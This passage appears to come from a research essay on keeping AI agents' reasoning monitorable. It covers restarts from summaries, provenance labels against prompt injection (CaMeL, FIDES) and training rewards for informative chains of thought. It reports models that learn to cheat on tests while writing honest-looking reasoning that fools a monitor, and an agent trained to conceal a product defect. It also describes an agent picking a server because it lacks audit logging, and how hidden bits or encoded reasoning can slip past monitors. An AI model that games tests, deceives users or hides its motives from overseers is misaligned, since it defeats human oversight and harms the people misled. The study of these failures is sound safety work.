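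A cache can also link agents if software passes its entries directly from one agent to another. Redwood Research's *proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* calls for companies to disclose whether their agents communicate this way or store shared memories as vectors. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the agents' text messages include everything that passes between them.

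Another idea is to reduce how much a model can compute between tokens. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes further training that encourages a model to stop partway through its layers when it can, so that it has to write out more of its reasoning. If a 60-layer model stopped at layer 30, the longest hidden calculation for that token would be half as long. But choosing delta takes only one lookup and one comparison, which would probably still fit in 30 layers.

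### Restarting from a short text

A more drastic option is to delete the cache. The model reasons for a while, the software keeps the question and a short piece of text, and the model starts again with nothing else in its context. If Q is the question, C is the text carried over, and steps 3 and 40 are on opposite sides of the restart, then

I(S₃ ; S₄₀ | Q) ≤ I(S₃ ; C | Q).

Anything from step 3 that affects step 40 must therefore pass through C, which a monitor can read. Paraphrasing also becomes simpler, because the software only has to reword the carried text, and the model builds a new cache from the reworded version anyway.

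The loss in accuracy seems to be small for many tasks. *The Markovian Thinker* describes a method called Delethink, which carries over the end of the previous chunk word for word instead of a summary. Existing models did worse on large crossword puzzles with Delethink. But a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained with Delethink to reason in chunks of about 8,000 tokens for up to 24,000 tokens in total, did at least as well as the same model trained with its full reasoning in view.

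*Reasoning Cache* has models summarise their own work, and reports that they can then reason for about ten times as long as they did in training. Developers may therefore adopt restarts to improve performance, whatever they think of monitoring.

But neither method was designed as a safety measure, and even a 500-token summary can hold up to 8,500 bits at 17 bits per token. A 128-bit access key would take up very little of that. The summary can also omit the reason for a decision, as the server agent's memory note did, so a monitor would still need the text from before the restart.

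A restart cuts only links that run through the deleted part of the context. An agent can also link steps across a restart by leaving a file, changing a setting or reopening the configuration file. If the configuration file was part of the original task, it will be in Q after every restart.

Developers can also divide the work between separate copies of a model and give each copy only the text it needs for its part. Schulz points out that a model trying to send itself a hidden message would then have to put it in the text that the intended copy will receive. Schulz also cites work by Sandoval and Rushing in which dividing tasks improved monitoring, but notes that this structure may reduce performance considerably and may not suit open-ended problems.

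### Tracking where data came from

Software can follow some links without reading the model's reasoning at all. It attaches a label to each piece of data to record where it came from and who may read it. When an operation combines two pieces of data, the result inherits the labels of both:

label(z) = label(x) ∪ label(y).

In the office example, the confidential file gets the label "confidential" at step 3. The summary at step 12 inherits the label, even if that word no longer appears in the text. When the agent tries to email the summary outside the company at step 30, the software checks the label and blocks the email. The check works no matter how many steps separate the file from the email, and it doesn't depend on what the agent intended.

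Text that a language model writes is hard to label because attention can reach everything in the context. A cautious system has to assume that every new sentence depends on everything the model has read. Once the agent opened one confidential file, such a system would stop it from sending anything outside the company, as Schneider's rule against sending after reading would. To avoid this, a system has to keep some data out of the model's context.

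CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues describe in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), does this with two models:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores tool results in variables, which the planning model can't read.
3. When the program needs something from messy text, such as an address in an email, a second model extracts it. This model has no access to tools.
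4. The interpreter passes labels from one variable to the next and checks them against a security policy before each tool call.

A malicious instruction in an email can therefore change the value of a variable, but not the list of actions in the program. While enforcing its policies, CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style work for agents, compared with 84% for an undefended system. This seven-percentage-point difference is within the range Motwani found for labelled memories.

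FIDES, from Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), is more flexible because its planning model can keep revising the plan as results come in. FIDES tracks both confidentiality and trustworthiness, and it hides labelled results in variables unless the planner needs to read them. An isolated model can also answer a narrow question about a hidden result, such as a yes-or-no question, which limits how much can leak into the plan.

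In the server example, a design like CaMeL would cut the original link. The planning model would never read the configuration file, so the line about audit logging couldn't lead it to choose delta. To select a server without an audit log, it would have to write that condition into the program, where a monitor could read it. But the program might instead have the second model pick a suitable server from the file. The interpreter would record that the choice came from the file, but the reason for it would again be unwritten.

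Labels also catch only what a policy forbids. Most companies would have a rule about sending confidential files to outsiders, but few would have one against letting log settings influence where a script runs. A system can ask the user to approve unclear cases, but users of Anthropic's coding agent approve the vast majority of such requests. The guarantees also cover only data that passes through the interpreter, so an agent with unrestricted command-line access could move data outside it.

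### Training models to write more of it down

Instead of restricting the model, developers could reward it for writing reasoning that explains its output. Anwar and colleagues estimate how informative a chain of thought is by comparing it with other chains that the model wrote for the same prompt:

Î = ln π(o | z, x) − ln [(1/16) Σₖ π(o | zₖ, x)],

where x is the prompt, z is the chain of thought, o is the output and π is the model's own probability. The sum covers a group of 16 chains, including z. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.1 after each of the other 15. The average is 0.144, so Î is ln(0.8 / 0.144), or about 1.7 nats. If the output were equally likely after every chain, Î would be zero. The training reward is this figure divided by the length of the output, then scaled and capped.

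Anwar and colleagues tested the reward on small Qwen models in three settings where cheating was possible. In one, a model could write code that passed two visible tests but not a third. In another, any negative number counted as a correct answer to a math problem. In the third, the Lean translation task, an empty statement would compile.

The models also received a reward whenever a monitor judged their reasoning to be honest. When trained with only that reward and the task reward, they learned to cheat while writing reasoning that looked honest. On the coding task, the model cheated less for about 400 training steps, then learned to fool the monitor and went back to cheating. When the researchers added the reward for informative reasoning, the coding model stopped cheating, the mathematics model never started, and the Lean model cheated less but didn't stop.

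GPT-5.4-mini also rated, from 0 to 4, how completely the reasoning accounted for the answer. The added reward raised the rating from 1.67 to 2.60 for coding and from 0.97 to 2.47 for Lean, but only from 3.27 to 3.33 for mathematics.

Avoiding direct pressure on the reasoning isn't enough to prevent these problems. In the mathematics and Lean settings, the reasoning became misleading even when the models were rewarded only for the task. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways this can happen when developers train only on outputs. First, a model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Second, since safe-looking reasoning makes safe-looking outputs more likely, training on outputs can reinforce that reasoning.

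### Repairing models that already hide their reasoning

In a June 2026 draft, Anwar and colleagues also used the reward to repair three models whose reasoning had become less informative. The repair training combined the reward for informative reasoning with a penalty for moving too far from the model's original outputs, and it used no task reward or monitor. The main text of the October version omits these experiments.

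The first model was a GPT-OSS-120B that the researchers had trained to reason briefly. Its median reasoning length had fallen from 886 tokens to 256, and its coverage, also a completeness rating from 0 to 1, from 0.89 to 0.74. Repair raised coverage to 0.81 with a median of 341 tokens, or to 0.86 with 598. Accuracy barely changed, so the drawback was longer reasoning.

The second was a Qwen model that had learned to cheat on the coding task while fooling its monitor. Repair brought the monitor's accuracy back to about 79%, its level before any reinforcement learning, and cheating fell below its original level.

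The third was a customer-service agent based on GPT-OSS-120B. Training on invented company documents had taught it to conceal a product defect and to keep the concealment out of its reasoning.

| Version | Denied the defect | Refused to answer | Disclosed the defect | Monitor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.7% | 0% | 99.3% | 97.8% |
| After training on the documents | 75.7% | 12.5% | 11.8% | 72.8% |
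| After repair | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The last figure is weak evidence about the reasoning, even though it looks like a complete recovery. The repaired agent never denied the defect, so a monitor that always output "not deceptive" would also have been right every time. The result shows that the training made the agent honest in this setting, but not that the training can make a model that is still deceptive write down its deception.

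Another experiment in the draft came closer to testing that. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested without mentioning it. Before training with the reward, Qwen3-32B's reasoning mentioned a test in 11.8% of responses. Afterwards, it did so in 28.1% if training included a strong penalty for changing the model's outputs, and in 7.2% if the penalty was weak. Anwar and colleagues couldn't establish whether the model was reporting something it had previously left out or had become more likely to suspect a test.

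### Rewarding the wrong kind of link

A model might also earn the reward without explaining anything. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B on science questions and in some runs told it how the reward worked. With a general description, the share of chains that contained the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. With a more detailed description that explained how to exploit the reward, the share was 26.0%. Anwar and colleagues conclude that current models don't seem to game the reward, because a judge found deliberate attempts to exploit it in only about 1% of responses. The rise in repeated answers makes that conclusion less reassuring, even though repeating an answer earns little when the other chains lead to the same answer.

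The reward may also lower accuracy. With the ordinary prompt, the model trained with the reward got 81.6% of the questions right, compared with 91.4% for a model trained on the task alone. But the runs with descriptions of the reward reached 90% or more, so the gap may partly be chance.

The June draft describes a more serious risk. The reward uses the model's own probabilities, so a code that only the model can read would earn as much reward as plain English. Anwar and colleagues found anecdotal signs of this, and suggest using a separate monitor's probabilities instead, so that a code the monitor can't read would earn no reward.

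Even that might not get the agent to state its motive. If the server agent wrote "delta keeps no audit log, so I'll use it", the probability that it chooses delta would rise from one in five to almost one, which would earn a reward of about 1.6 nats before scaling. It would earn the same reward by writing only "I'll use delta", which leaves out the motive.
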